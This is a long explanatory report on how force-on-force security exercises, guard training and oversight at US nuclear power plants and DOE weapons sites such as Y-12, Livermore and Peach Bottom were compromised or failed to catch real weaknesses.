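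A team with a reputation for aggression was probably not deliberately losing exercises as a routine. But that reputation doesn't settle the 2004 objection, which was about favouritism, because a team can be aggressive at most plants and still go easier on a few.

### A second team

The Commission reaffirmed the use of an industry-supplied team in 2008 and kept its supervision divided. NEI handled administration, such as pay, scheduling and training, while the NRC directed the team in the exercises. This kept the industry from giving the attackers orders during an inspection, though it still managed their employment.

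Two large plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, left NEI in February 2018 and could not agree on terms for continued use of its attackers. They proposed a team of their own, the Joint Composite Adversary Force. In their first version, according to the NRC's *Options for a Long-Term Alternative to the Nuclear Energy Institute Composite Adversary* (2019), each company's guards would have attacked that company's own plants, so the attackers would have hurt their employer by winning. The proposal also failed to separate the attackers' managers from the guards' managers. The NRC approved the team after about four months and supervised it more closely, which cost the two companies an extra $455,296 in 2018.

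NRC staff then compared three long-term options: teams managed by the industry, a team from an independent contractor, and one from the West Virginia National Guard. They rated the industry's teams as the greatest conflict-of-interest risk and the National Guard as the smallest. The National Guard also appeared cheapest, although the staff had little information about the industry's costs. They still recommended the industry's teams, which already existed, gave licensees the most flexibility and sent experienced attackers back to the plants. Some of the staff preferred the National Guard. The Commission agreed with the recommendation in October 2019.

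The staff reported that neither team had shown any indication of an actual conflict of interest. After 15 years, that is mildly reassuring about gross cheating, but much less so about subtle favouritism, which might have left no trace.

They also admitted that the NRC had no contingency plan for supplying attackers itself. In 2003, the Commission had wanted a replacement ready, and in 2004 the NRC had told the public that it might develop its own team if the industry's fell short. The possibility of losing the job was one of the few pressures on the industry to keep its voluntary commitments. With no replacement ready, the NRC could not have dropped the industry's team without delaying exercises that the law requires every three years.

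According to the NRC, the safeguards include having its inspectors and special-operations advisers supervise both teams until licensees take over the exercises. The inspectors and advisers check that the attackers are prepared and look for conflicts of interest.

### What separation inside one company can achieve

Separate reporting lines make it harder for a manager on the guards' side to give the attackers orders or see their plans. Anyone who wants to rig an exercise has to involve more people, one of whom may reveal it. But the two divisions still have the same owner, and the separation doesn't last if people move between them. In March 2006, the head of Wackenhut's attack team took an operations job elsewhere in the company. The attackers themselves were supposed to go back to guarding plants, which the NRC's staff had seen as the main benefit of using them, but an attacker who expects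 to return to a guard company has a reason not to embarrass it.

Outside observers can make up for some of this, but they are better at catching leaks to the guards than at noticing when attackers hold back. NRC inspectors knew where each guard was posted and how long it should take to reach the next position, so a guard who moved too early would stand out. They had no comparable timetable for a full-effort attack, so they had to rely on the judgement of the contractors who followed the attackers. An NRC official conceded that nobody could observe everything.

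If Wackenhut's attackers favoured Wackenhut's guards, those guards should have lost less often than other companies' guards. Neither of the Inspector General's reports makes this comparison, and it would have proved little. With 32 sites in each group and three exercises per site, a three-year cycle would produce 96 exercises per group. Suppose the attackers won 5 percent of exercises at competitors' sites and 2.5 percent at Wackenhut's. They would win about five exercises in the first group and two or three in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, the NRC would need about 900 exercises in each group, which would take 28 years. Since the results could not reveal favouritism in any useful time, it was safer to use attackers whose employer gained nothing when the guards won.

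## How were tests at nuclear weapons sites compromised, and what did DOE change?

Guards compromised security tests at Y-12, the uranium site in Tennessee. Two of them saw the attack scenarios before a test in 2003, and witnesses described similar cheating going back to the mid-1980s. DOE now tests its sites with its own attack team and with inspectors who do not report to the sites. In 2008 those inspectors found serious weaknesses at a California laboratory that local officials had given top marks a few months earlier. But in 2012 guards got the answers to another Y-12 test, and the leak began with a copy that DOE's inspectors had sent to the site for review.

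### The test of June 26, 2003

The guards won all four mock attacks that day, including the two that simulations had predicted they would lose. The site manager then opened an inquiry and later asked the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General to help. Its investigators confirmed that two Wackenhut employees had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before they helped defend the site.

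The simulations revealed more than the attackers' general tactics. When the investigators watched them, they realised that a guard could tell from certain events which of the four attacks had begun, and could send colleagues to the right place without waiting to see where the attackers were going. The order of the targets was also secret, but investigators heard that word of the remaining order spread among the lower-ranking guards after the first attack.

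The two employees denied that the simulations had influenced their actions or the directions they gave others. Even if they meant to be fair, they could hardly have forgotten what they had seen. An expert on the simulation program at Sandia National Laboratories, another DOE site, thought watching the scenarios beforehand revealed too much information. A senior official at BWXT Y-12, the company that operated the site, said the advantage was large enough to cast doubt on the results.

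Jean Burleson, a senior vice president of Wackenhut's government subsidiary, said the two were standing in for absent supervisors, according to the Associated Press' *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. He said the absent supervisors had reviewed the same material with other supervisors two weeks earlier. If so, nobody had singled the two out for a tip. But his explanation also implies that more supervisors knew about the attacks, and that some had known for two weeks.

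Burleson added, "If we had lost the exercise, it wouldn't have been an issue." He was probably right, and that should have worried DOE. The site manager grew suspicious only because the result contradicted the simulations. If the simulations had predicted four wins, the same leak would have produced the expected result, and there would probably have been no inquiry.

The investigators concluded that nobody should rely on the test. The simulations that predicted the guards would lose two of the attacks could have been wrong. The live test was held partly to check them, but the leak made that impossible.

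### Other ways to rig a test

Witnesses told the investigators about many other improper actions at DOE's Oak Ridge sites, which include Y-12 and a national laboratory. Several companies had held the guard contract since the mid-1980s, and Wackenhut took over in January 2000, after most of the period in question. The table groups the alleged methods by the advantage they gave the guards.

| Advantage | What witnesses described | What might expose it |
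|---|---|---|
| Knowing the plan | Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would hit, what their target was and whether they would stage a diversion. A guard followed the attackers as they toured the site before an exercise. | A witness, or a surprising result |
| Better positions | Guards parked trucks and other obstacles where they could shoot from behind them. They trained for the building under attack and sometimes followed an oral plan that differed from the site's official one. | Comparing the defence with the written plan and an ordinary day |
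| More or better guards | Managers replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones. They also armed relief guards and held them on stand-by, which could add six or seven people to a shift. | Comparing the exercise roster with ordinary shifts |
| Surviving simulated gunfire | Guards removed the batteries from their MILES gear, put them in backwards or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline. | Inspecting the gear and its electronic records |

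Guards who know the attack plan can make better use of the other methods, because a parked truck provides good cover only if it is near the right building. In the most detailed allegation, managers reportedly told guards the building, the target, the exact number of attackers and the location of the diversion about three weeks before an exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, which gave the guards time to devise a special defence.

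Wackenhut had already dealt with one of the methods, the use of stand-by guards in exercises. After learning of it in late 2000 or 2001, its managers began taking a "snapshot" of where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. This makes it harder to add guards at the last minute, but a manager who knows the date can still put the best guards on that shift.

The site had also bought new MILES gear in 2000 that kept electronic records. Staff could use these records to reconstruct what each participant did and detect some kinds of tampering, but nobody reconstructed the two tests that the investigators reviewed. Mud could also block the new sensors as easily as the old ones.

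### How strong the evidence is

The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described a pattern of cheating. The Associated Press overstated how many did so when it wrote that the compelling testimony had come from more than 30 people. The investigators found these witnesses credible because their jobs had put them in a position to know. But the investigators found no documents that supported or refuted the allegations, and the witnesses knew of none.

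Witnesses named two Wackenhut employees, who both denied ever giving guards secret information about a test. The two employees said that Wackenhut focused its training on the most vulnerable parts of the site, which the tests also targeted, so a colleague could easily mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. This might explain why guards practised at the right building, but not how they could have known the exact number of attackers.

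Some of the allegations have better support than others. Burleson admitted that the two supervisors had seen the exercise plans in June 2003 but denied that this was wrong. A Wackenhut official had acknowledged to a senior DOE official that stand-by guards had been used. One of the two accused employees knew that guards had tampered with MILES gear years earlier, but said that someone had been caught and the problem corrected. The claim that managers had leaked targets since the 1980s rests on testimony alone. It is probably true of some exercises, since several people with relevant jobs gave similar accounts, but nobody can tell how many exercises were affected or which results would have been different without the leaks.

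### Who gained from a win

Wackenhut helped plan the tests in detail and supplied the guards who took them. DOE also based the company's award fee, a performance payment, partly on how well it protected the site. For the period through July 2003, which included the tainted test, the plant paid Wackenhut $2.2 million in award fees and rated its work "outstanding", according to the Associated Press.

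The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General recommended that officials consider its findings when they set the fee. It also asked them to reconsider whether one contractor should both plan a test and take it, and to build stronger barriers between planners and guards. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons sites, agreed with the recommendations.

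Linking pay to performance is sensible if the test is honest, because a contractor then earns more by guarding the site better. A contractor that can influence the test can also earn more by rigging it, which costs less than better guards. An honest failure can be expensive. NNSA cut the fee of the company running Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California from a possible $53.7 million to $37.7 million for fiscal year 2008, partly because of a failed security test, according to POGO's *Livermore Lab Has to Pay for Safety and Security Problems*. That fee covered managing the whole laboratory, so it isn't comparable with Wackenhut's.

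But people also leak tests when no contractor's fee is at stake. DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security (HSS) employed the federal agents who protect the Secretary of Energy and was supposed to test them every year without warning. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Mismanagement of the Department of Energy's Executive Protection Operations* (2013) found that HSS officials compromised the tests in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Managers told agents about a test the day before, and in 2011 they held a practice test. In 2012, two agents said that the evaluator had coached them or given them answers, though the evaluator called it guidance.

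The evaluator then reported that the agents had walked through the corridors and shown how they would take cover. They had not, because visitors were nearby. Managers said they had misread the no-notice rule and treated the tests as training. The investigators accepted that the leak was inadvertent but could not explain the false results. Wanting to help colleagues pass can evidently compromise a test as much as the prospect of a fee. The case is also awkward because HSS was responsible for independent inspections of the weapons sites.

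### The leaked answers of 2012

HSS inspected Y-12 in August 2012, a month after intruders had broken into the site. The inspection included a written test of what the guards knew about security. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the questions and answers reached the people who were about to take it:

1. HSS sent the draft by encrypted email to trusted agents and asked for comments. The recipients were at NNSA's local office and at B&W Y-12, the company that then operated the site.
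2. B&W forwarded it to a manager at WSI-Oak Ridge, the subcontractor that supplied the guards. He was not a trusted agent.
3. The manager forwarded it to two officers, who weren't trusted agents either. One of them commented on the draft, mentioned it at a daily meeting and emailed it to the shift captains as a study aid.
4. At least two captains passed it on to their subordinates. A lieutenant made copies for the guards.
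5. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, the night before the test, an HSS inspector found a copy in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him.

HSS suspended the testing and rewrote the questions. If the inspector had not happened to see the copy, he and his colleagues would probably have trusted the results.

WSI-Oak Ridge staff all denied intending to cheat. They said they had overlooked the header marking the document as a test and had taken it for practice questions like those they already used. The investigators had no direct evidence of intent but did not believe that everyone had missed the header. The officer who wrote to the captains had also warned them that it would not be a good idea for a guard "to have these in hand during an audit".

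A second version of that email, without the warning, later turned up. WSI-Oak Ridge had included both versions in its reply to B&W's formal demand that it correct the problem. The officer said he had edited the message because he feared people would misunderstand it, then changed his mind and printed the edited version by mistake. The investigators could not determine whether this was an error or an attempted cover-up. His employer fired him because it thought he had not been fully truthful about the discrepancy.

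HSS needed someone who knew Y-12 to check the questions, so it had sent the test to B&W, which then reviewed a test of its own security operation. The federal security official at the site also received a copy but said that commenting on it was not his role. HSS officials explained that their federal colleagues at many sites did not know enough about guard operations to help.

NNSA blamed the leak on a contractor official who had abused his position as a trusted agent. The investigators agreed that he had failed to protect the test, but they also blamed the shortage of federal officials who knew enough to review it. Their explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why he had the test. He also told them that he had shared test material with guard managers while in a similar job at another high-security site, so the problem was not limited to Y-12. Other tests may have leaked without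 anyone noticing.

He had a partial excuse, because DOE's order on trusted agents mentioned mock attacks and similar exercises but not written tests, and the email from HSS included no instructions about secrecy. HSS afterwards began marking test documents more clearly and using email that recipients could not forward. In at least one case, its staff checked a test with the site in person. These measures make careless forwarding harder, but they can't stop a trusted agent from revealing a test's contents.

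### What happened to the faults that exercises found

Even an honest exercise does little good if the site doesn't fix the problems it reveals. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of Implementation of Corrective Actions Resulting From Force-on-Force Performance Tests* (2003) followed up on mock attacks that DOE's oversight office had held in 2000. Those attacks took place at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, and at Technical Area 18 of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

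The exercises at Pantex produced one finding, which DOE confirmed as fixed about nine months after the last exercise. The exercises at Los Alamos in October 2000 produced six, and all of them were still open when the investigators visited in early 2002. Some of the delay was reasonable, since the repairs included a major construction project and reviews by outside agencies. But the faults were not trivial. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, an investigation finished in 2001, reported that mock terrorists had gained control of sensitive nuclear material in an exercise at Los Alamos in October 2000.

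Los Alamos also kept poor records of its progress. Its files had no evidence that four intermediate steps were complete, and they wrongly listed two others as complete. One key step was mistakenly given two extra years because the right officials were not consulted. A manager who relied on these files would have thought the site was closer to being secure than it was.

Pantex had fixed the one fault that the exercises found, but while checking it, investigators saw a guard on patrol without his protective mask. Supervisors were supposed to check everyone's equipment before the shift started. Union agreements did not allow checks before paid time began, so supervisors checked guards in the armoury instead, where a safety practice kept guards from bringing all their gear. As a result, guards could still go on duty without essential equipment.

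### DOE's own inspectors and attackers

DOE's independent oversight office had already run the exercises of 2000, so it was not created in response to the cheating at Y-12. It has since been moved within the department and renamed several times. By 2008 it was part of HSS, and its work now belongs to the Office of Enterprise Assessments. The office has always been independent of the sites, but it has remained part of DOE. In 2001 POGO wanted Congress to take it out of the department and have it report directly to Congress.

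The office criticised how DOE tested its sites. In a memorandum that POGO published, the office's staff listed weapons and tools that real attackers could easily get but that the sites' plans tended to leave out, including smoke, grenades and armour-piercing ammunition. They warned that these omissions could make the guards look better than they were. POGO's sources, including people who had conducted the tests, claimed that the defences failed more than half the time. DOE keeps the actual figure secret, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

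Many of the attackers in those years came from the military. In one exercise at Los Alamos, an Army Special Forces team "stole" enough uranium for several weapons and wheeled it away in a garden cart. DOE complained that the attack was unfair. Soldiers had no guard contract to protect, but DOE needed a team that was regularly available and knew its rules.

DOE now uses a Composite Adversary Team, which is separate from the industry's similarly named force for NRC exercises. The team existed by 2008, when the DOE Office of Security Evaluations' *Composite Adversary Team Brochure* described it as a group of specially trained guards and federal agents from across DOE. Under the office's rules that year, they played terrorists willing to die for their cause.

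According to the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Composite Adversary Team Program Manual* (2025), the team now has a full-time core that works for the oversight office and runs the team's training and operations. The other members, who join for training and tests, are guards from DOE sites and federal agents who transport nuclear weapons and materials. Site managers nominate them, and the core staff interview them. To become full members, they must complete an introductory course and the annual training and take part in one mock attack.

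Mock attackers learn to breach obstacles, stage diversions, ambush convoys and escape with what they have stolen. Before the final training exercise, each team's leader presents the attack plan to senior advisers, who ask about rehearsals and what the team will do if something goes wrong. The training addresses a weakness of the NRC's old programme, whose improvised attackers had trained only to defend.

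The arrangement reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. DOE controls the team instead of the contractors, but the borrowed guards still have employers at the sites and will eventually return to work full time beside people they may have had to defeat. The industry's team has a similar conflict, but a guard company also manages its attackers.

### Shorter notice, approved scenarios and scoring

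The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *EA-20 Appraisal Guide* (2026) lists limited-notice performance tests as well as force-on-force exercises. Short notice makes some of the Oak Ridge methods much harder, because guards who hear about a test the day before can't spend three weeks devising a special defence or training for one building. They can still cover their sensors, and the two supervisors in June 2003 needed only a day. A test with no warning would be better still, but full mock attacks need some preparation because armed guards who don't know that an attack is simulated might use real weapons.

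DOE's catalogues of approved scenarios keep inspectors from inventing impossible attacks. But the site's own staff write the entries, so federal approval is a useful check only if the official understands the site well enough to notice what is missing. In 2012, HSS officials said that many of their federal colleagues could not even review a written test.

Scoring can also go wrong when nobody is cheating. According to POGO, guards at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant near Denver, counted some exercises between 1998 and 2000 as successes because they had "killed" every attacker. An alarm had sent everyone out of the building, and the guards had also "shot" employees, exercise staff and one another. If POGO's account is accurate, the guards met their goal with a defence that would be unacceptable in a real attack.

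DOE's inspectors consider more than who wins a mock attack. In 2008 they rated each area of a site's security as showing effective performance, needing improvement or having a significant weakness. They based the guards' rating on mock attacks and smaller tests of their skills, so guards who won by luck would not necessarily be rated well. The NRC plans to use DOE's method of scoring scenarios. DOE does not appear to have published evidence that the scoring or the catalogues have made its tests harder to rig.

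### What the inspectors found at Livermore

The best public test of DOE's oversight took place at Livermore in April 2008. The laboratory stored plutonium and highly enriched uranium in its Superblock complex, about an hour from San Francisco. Mock attackers defeated the guards and reached a simulated stock of nuclear material, according to POGO's *Livermore Mock Terrorists Exercise Ends in Debacle*. DOE's inspectors gave the guards the lowest possible rating.

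Livermore had appeared well protected. It had an approved security plan, it had passed a mock attack in December 2006, and NNSA's local office had rated its security performance 100 percent satisfactory in September 2007. It also faced an easier standard than most DOE sites. Because NNSA planned to remove the material, it held Livermore to the 2003 design basis threat rather than the tougher 2005 version.

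GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2009) reports the inspectors' finding that the guards did well in individual tests but fought poorly as a team. They communicated badly, some failed to go to their assigned fighting positions, and their commanders struggled to direct them. The laboratory had skipped its annual mock attack in 2007, so the guards had not practised a full defence for 16 months.

One of the guards' most important weapons, a machine gun mounted on an armoured vehicle, had many technical faults. Safety and environmental concerns had kept the guards from testing it at the Superblock or training with it at a nearby range. The Washington Times (2008) quoted POGO as saying that the hydraulic system for raising the gun had failed.

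The laboratory had nevertheless reported completing every required test of the weapon. Those tests measured how quickly officers could reach the vehicle and move it into position, not whether the gun would work in an attack. The quarterly reports recorded that the tests had taken place but not their results, so the laboratory could produce a reassuring record without anyone cheating.

During the exercise, controllers failed to tell participants about simulated explosions and other events, which may have affected the result. But the faulty gun and the skipped exercises were problems regardless of who won. In all, the inspectors found 54 deficiencies at the laboratory, 16 of them in cybersecurity.

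NNSA's local office had missed most of these problems, even though its staff were federal employees who had no stake in the contractor's fee. The office's own officials said that the staff who did its surveys needed more training. A DOE official told GAO that both the office's surveys and the laboratory's self-assessments were "broken". The inspectors who found the problems came from outside the site, had more expertise and tested the guards in mock attacks.

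The inspectors found no deficiencies in how Livermore tracked its nuclear material, and officials said Livermore's self-assessments in that area covered everything and included proper performance tests. This is only one area, but it suggests that a site can find its own faults if it tests thoroughly.

The laboratory quickly reassigned some staff, increased the guards' training and began holding mock attacks every quarter. The guards succeeded in four full-scale exercises in August and November 2008. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *U.S. Department of Energy review shows strengthened security posture*, they later repelled DOE's attack team. This was probably during the follow-up inspection that DOE had planned for April 2009.

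The win against DOE's team is the most persuasive result, since the laboratory ran the other four exercises itself. Even if all five were fair, five straight wins cannot rule out a loss rate of 45 percent. They are still a clear improvement on April 2008, and the repairs to the gun and the extra practice are better reasons for confidence than the wins.

Keeping the improvements was the harder problem. In 1999, DOE found that Livermore could not properly assess its own vulnerabilities. The laboratory had corrected this by 2000, but inspectors found deficiencies in the same area in 2008. GAO therefore recommended that NNSA reward Livermore's contractor for sustaining its improvements, not just for making them. Such a reward would at least depend on more than winning a single test.

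## What did guard-force scandals reveal that exercises had missed?

In April 2006, the NRC ran a force-on-force exercise at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and reported no findings. Eleven months later, a guard there filmed five colleagues asleep in the room where they were supposed to be waiting to respond to an attack. In July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores its weapons uranium. Announced exercises show how well guards fight when they are expecting an attack. These two cases showed how guards performed on ordinary days, and no inspector discovered either problem.

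### Asleep in the ready room

Wackenhut, which also ran the industry's attack team, guarded Peach Bottom for its owner, Exelon. Guards who were not on patrol or at an observation post spent part of their 12-hour shifts in a "ready room", where they could read, eat or relax. They had to be able to respond at once, so the plant's strategy depended on them being awake. The plant had set up the room in 2004, partly to strengthen its defence in NRC exercises, according to an NRC inspection report (2007).

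The guard filmed his colleagues on March 12, June 9, June 20 and August 10, 2007. His videos show ten guards from the same team, on both day and night shifts. Several were asleep at once, which left the plant with fewer available guards than the required minimum. Supervisors would have had difficulty surprising them because the room was locked and a file cabinet blocked the view from outside.

The guard did try to raise the matter at the plant. In April he showed the videos to a maintenance technician at a Little League game. The technician told his own supervisor, who said the guard should take it to the security supervisor. In June the guard told a field supervisor, who passed the sleepers' names to the lead supervisor. Later that month, the lead supervisor and a shift supervisor told him to stop bringing video devices into the plant.

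Managers also knew the room was uncomfortable. In April a plant committee declined to spend $150,000 on further renovations. Exelon moved the guards to a larger room with a more moderate temperature on July 19, but three weeks later the guard filmed three more colleagues asleep.

### How the NRC handled the first warning

A former Wackenhut security manager had written to the NRC in March on behalf of guards who were afraid to complain themselves. His letter arrived 15 days after the guard made the first video. He explained that guards took naps of 10 to 15 minutes or longer, woke to answer radio checks and went back to sleep, and that colleagues woke those who might miss a call. He suggested hidden cameras in the guard towers and in "personnel staging areas", meaning the ready room. He also asked the NRC not to contact him or tell Exelon or Wackenhut about the letter. The NRC Office of the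 Inspector General later examined what happened to it.

The NRC's regional office decided that the letter did not raise an immediate safety issue. The letter contained no names or dates, and the NRC had looked into similar claims in 2005 without confirming them. One engineer also thought the letter contradicted itself, because its author claimed both that guards had seen colleagues asleep in the towers and that the sleepers were out of sight, though both could easily have been true on different nights.

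On April 30 the NRC asked Exelon to investigate, but its request left out how guards got through radio checks and the suggestion to watch the staging areas. Exelon's two investigators focused on the towers, which the NRC had named, and never visited the ready room. A month later, Exelon reported that it could not substantiate any of the claims. The NRC could have noticed a weakness in each part of Exelon's case.

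| What Exelon relied on | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Random radio checks | According to the letter, guards woke up to answer them |
| A rule that guards stand and walk about every 15 minutes | The NRC did not ask how Exelon enforced it |
| Supervisors' visits to each fixed post at least twice a shift | Guards in the towers always had advance notice |
| Random observation of guards in the towers | The NRC's own staff thought this was generally impossible |
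| Interviews with five managers and nine guards | None of the nine belonged to the filmed team, which was off duty |

The NRC inspector who reviewed this response concluded that, short of surveillance, random radio checks were the only feasible way to catch a sleeping guard. He telephoned the plant to ask how the checks worked and was satisfied with the answer, although the letter had already explained how guards got around the checks. The NRC closed the file on August 22, twelve days after the guard made his last video.

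On September 10, a reporter from the New York television station WCBS told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom. He gave no names or dates either, but this time the regional office treated the claim as a potentially significant safety issue that same day. The Inspector General's office called the two assessments inconsistent. Although a video is better evidence than a letter, the danger was the same in March, and looking into the ready room then would have taken very little effort.

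Checking for sleeping guards would have been especially easy because four NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection at Peach Bottom on April 30, the day the NRC wrote to Exelon. At least two of them knew about the letter, but only because one had attended a meeting about it. Nobody asked the inspectors to look for sleeping guards, and they found none.

The NRC's own reviewers criticized the agency less than the Inspector General's office did. NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) concluded that staff had followed procedure on two of the letter's three claims, that guards were sleeping and that they feared retaliation. The reviewers thought staff should have examined Exelon's answer more thoroughly on the third claim, that Exelon's managers knew about the sleeping and had not dealt with it properly. The Inspector General's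 office objected to sending Exelon the claims about retaliation and managers' inaction at all, because NRC rules said staff should not refer allegations against a licensee's management to the licensee.

The reviewers answered that the claim about managers was too vague for the NRC to open its own investigation. That may be true, but it is not a reason to have the managers' company investigate them, a practice POGO called "an inherent conflict of interest". The Inspector General's office has the better argument, although Exelon did use corporate investigators who did not report to the plant's managers.

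### The penalties

The guard who made the videos lost his unescorted access to the plant on September 17 because of "trustworthiness concerns and procedure violations". He had ignored an instruction about cameras, which a nuclear plant has good reasons to restrict. Nine of the guards who had slept went on administrative hold four days later, so his colleagues could see that he was kept out first, even though he had exposed the problem.

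Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract at Peach Bottom and took over the guarding on November 1. It later did the same at all ten of its nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*. The NRC gave the case a preliminary rating of at least low to moderate security significance. Its inspectors judged that the guards' sleeping had weakened parts of the defence without significantly degrading the plant's overall security. They had timed how quickly guards could reach critical positions, but the NRC kept the details of its analysis secret.

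In January 2009 the NRC proposed fining Exelon $65,000. Its investigators had concluded that several guards were deliberately inattentive on multiple occasions, according to Good Jobs First, which keeps a database of corporate penalties. SecurityInfoWatch's *NRC proposes $65K fine over napping nuke plant guards* (2009) reported that Exelon said it would pay. The NRC also credited the company with acting quickly once the videos came out.

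*Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar* says the fine was no deterrent for a company that had made $2.7 billion in 2008, and that the NRC could have fined Exelon up to $23 million, at $130,000 per violation per day. That total assumes a violation every day from March to September, but the videos document violations on only four dates. One violation on each date would have allowed a maximum of $520,000, which is eight times the actual fine but still trivial for Exelon. Losing the contract probably hurt Wackenhut more than the fine hurt Exelon.

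The NRC also found misconduct by guards at plants other than Peach Bottom. A 2006 investigation found that Wackenhut guards at Turkey Point in Florida had been "wilfully inattentive to duty", and two years later the agency proposed a $130,000 fine against the plant's owner, World Nuclear News reported. The NRC also concluded that a security sergeant at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee had deliberately falsified an inventory of security equipment. Inspectors who rely on a false inventory may believe that guards have equipment they lack.

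### The break-in at Y-12

On July 28, 2012, Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli cut through the perimeter fences at Y-12 and walked to the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility. They defaced it with spray paint and blood, according to Security Magazine. One of the three was an 82-year-old nun (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*). The site was supposed to stop trained, armed attackers, but it had let three protesters reach the building's outer wall. They did not reach the uranium, and a thief would still have had to get into the building and out again.

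The guards had alarms to respond to, but DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes "troubling displays of ineptitude" in how they responded. It also found that people had misunderstood security protocols and communicated poorly. The site had failed to maintain critical security equipment and relied too heavily on compensatory measures, the temporary substitutes used when normal protection is not working.

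There had been early signs of some of these problems, but the DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that neither the contractor's own assurance system nor federal oversight had recognised and corrected them. DOE officials described the government's approach to contractors at its high-security sites as "eyes on, hands off". The investigators found that federal officials had not taken an active enough role at Y-12.

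After the break-in, officials temporarily suspended nuclear operations at the site. Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported that they gave B&W Y-12, the site's operator, 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract. Prosecutors charged the activists with trespassing and damaging property. DOE also sent inspectors, whose written test leaked to the guards a month after the break-in.

A mock attack might have exposed the poor communications, as one had at Livermore in 2008. It would have been a worse test of how guards treat an alarm, because guards in an exercise know that an alarm probably means an attack. On an ordinary night, they first have to decide whether to believe it. DOE could test that decision more cheaply by setting off one sensor without warning and watching what the guards do. Someone with the authority to get equipment repaired could find what has been neglected by checking it,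 without a mock attack.

### Training on paper

Y-12 had also had problems with the day-to-day readiness of its guards years before the break-in. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Training at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge Reservation* (2005) began with an allegation that one guard had received credit for training he never had. Investigators confirmed the essence of the allegation and also found that some guards had signed attendance rosters for on-the-job training without receiving any. Supervisors would ask guards whether they needed training on a topic, and those who said no could sign the roster anyway. On four occasions somebody had falsified a signature, but the investigators could not find out who.

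The combat training records were also unreliable. Y-12's plan called for 154 hours of refresher training a year for each member of its special response team, which was supposed to fight the most capable attackers. Members in the investigators' sample trained for an average of 89 hours but received credit for all 154. On one day, they trained for four and a half hours and got credit for 12 courses that should have taken 24 hours. Wackenhut reported the planned hours to DOE as completed. It also claimed, in a self-evaluation for its award fee, that it had met all its training objectives.

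Wackenhut argued that it trained guards to a standard rather than for a set time, and that passing DOE's qualification tests was what counted. DOE managers agreed and added that about 98 percent of guards passed the annual fitness test. Hours are a poor measure of skill. But that does not excuse reporting hours nobody had worked, and guards at another major DOE site spent close to the full planned time in training.

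DOE's independent oversight office had also reviewed some Oak Ridge guards in fiscal year 2004 and found certain tactical skills deficient. Many of the courses the guards had cut short were in tactics. The investigators did not show that the missing training caused the deficiencies, though it probably contributed. Testing guards' skills can therefore detect the effects of poor training, but exposing the false paperwork took an allegation and a comparison of training records with payroll and site-access records.

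Overtime left guards little time for training. DOE's manual limited them to 60 hours a week. In fiscal year 2004, 39 percent of Y-12's special response team and 28 percent of its other guards averaged more than that, and over 40 percent of these guards worked more than 70 hours. The site paid guards to exercise on their own time and trusted them to do it. All ten guards the investigators asked admitted they sometimes skipped it, and blamed overtime.

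Other weapons sites had similar troubles after September 11, 2001, when DOE wanted more protection than its guard forces could easily provide. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Department's Protective Forces* (2003) describes cancelled holidays, lost training and low morale. Officials told the auditors that guards at three of the nine NNSA sites were fatigued, which could make them less effective. In December 2002, 22 percent of NNSA's guards could not perform some or all of their duties because of delays and other problems with their security clearances. When a strike threatened Pantex, its managers asked for about 100 replacement guards, and headquarters found about 25. A site can field a full team for an exercise without having enough rested, qualified guards for the rest of the year.

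### Capability and readiness

An announced exercise mostly measures the guards' capability, which is how well they can defend the site when enough of them are awake, trained and equipped. It is a weaker measure of their readiness, which is whether they are in that condition at a given moment.

Guards who are not always ready can be much less likely to stop an attack than exercises suggest. Suppose they are ready for a fraction *r* of the time, and win with probability *a* when ready and *b* when not. Their chance of defeating an attack at a random moment is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. If they are ready 80 percent of the time and win 95 percent of fights when ready but only 30 percent otherwise, their overall chance is 82 percent. If the NRC held exercises only when the guards were ready, it would estimate 95 percent. Running more of these exercises would reduce the uncertainty about *a* but provide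 no information about *r*.

Real attackers might not choose a random moment either. If an insider told them when the ready-room team was asleep, the guards' chance of stopping them in this example would be 30 percent. The design basis threat includes insiders, so the NRC expects plants to defend against this.

### Whether finding such faults was the exercises' job

A defender of force-on-force exercises could fairly object that they weren't designed to catch sleeping guards or false signatures, just as a driving test isn't designed to predict which drivers will later fall asleep at the wheel. The NRC has other inspections for the daily state of a guard force.

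This is right about the purpose of the exercises, but it only helps if the other inspections work. The NRC had 11 procedures for routine security inspections in 2007. Inspectors had to observe guards by day and night, interview them and review their working hours, but no procedure told them how to look for sleeping guards. The NRC's reviewers thought ordinary inspection methods would most likely have missed sleeping guards in Peach Bottom's towers and old ready room anyway. At Y-12 in 2012, routine oversight also missed the early signs.

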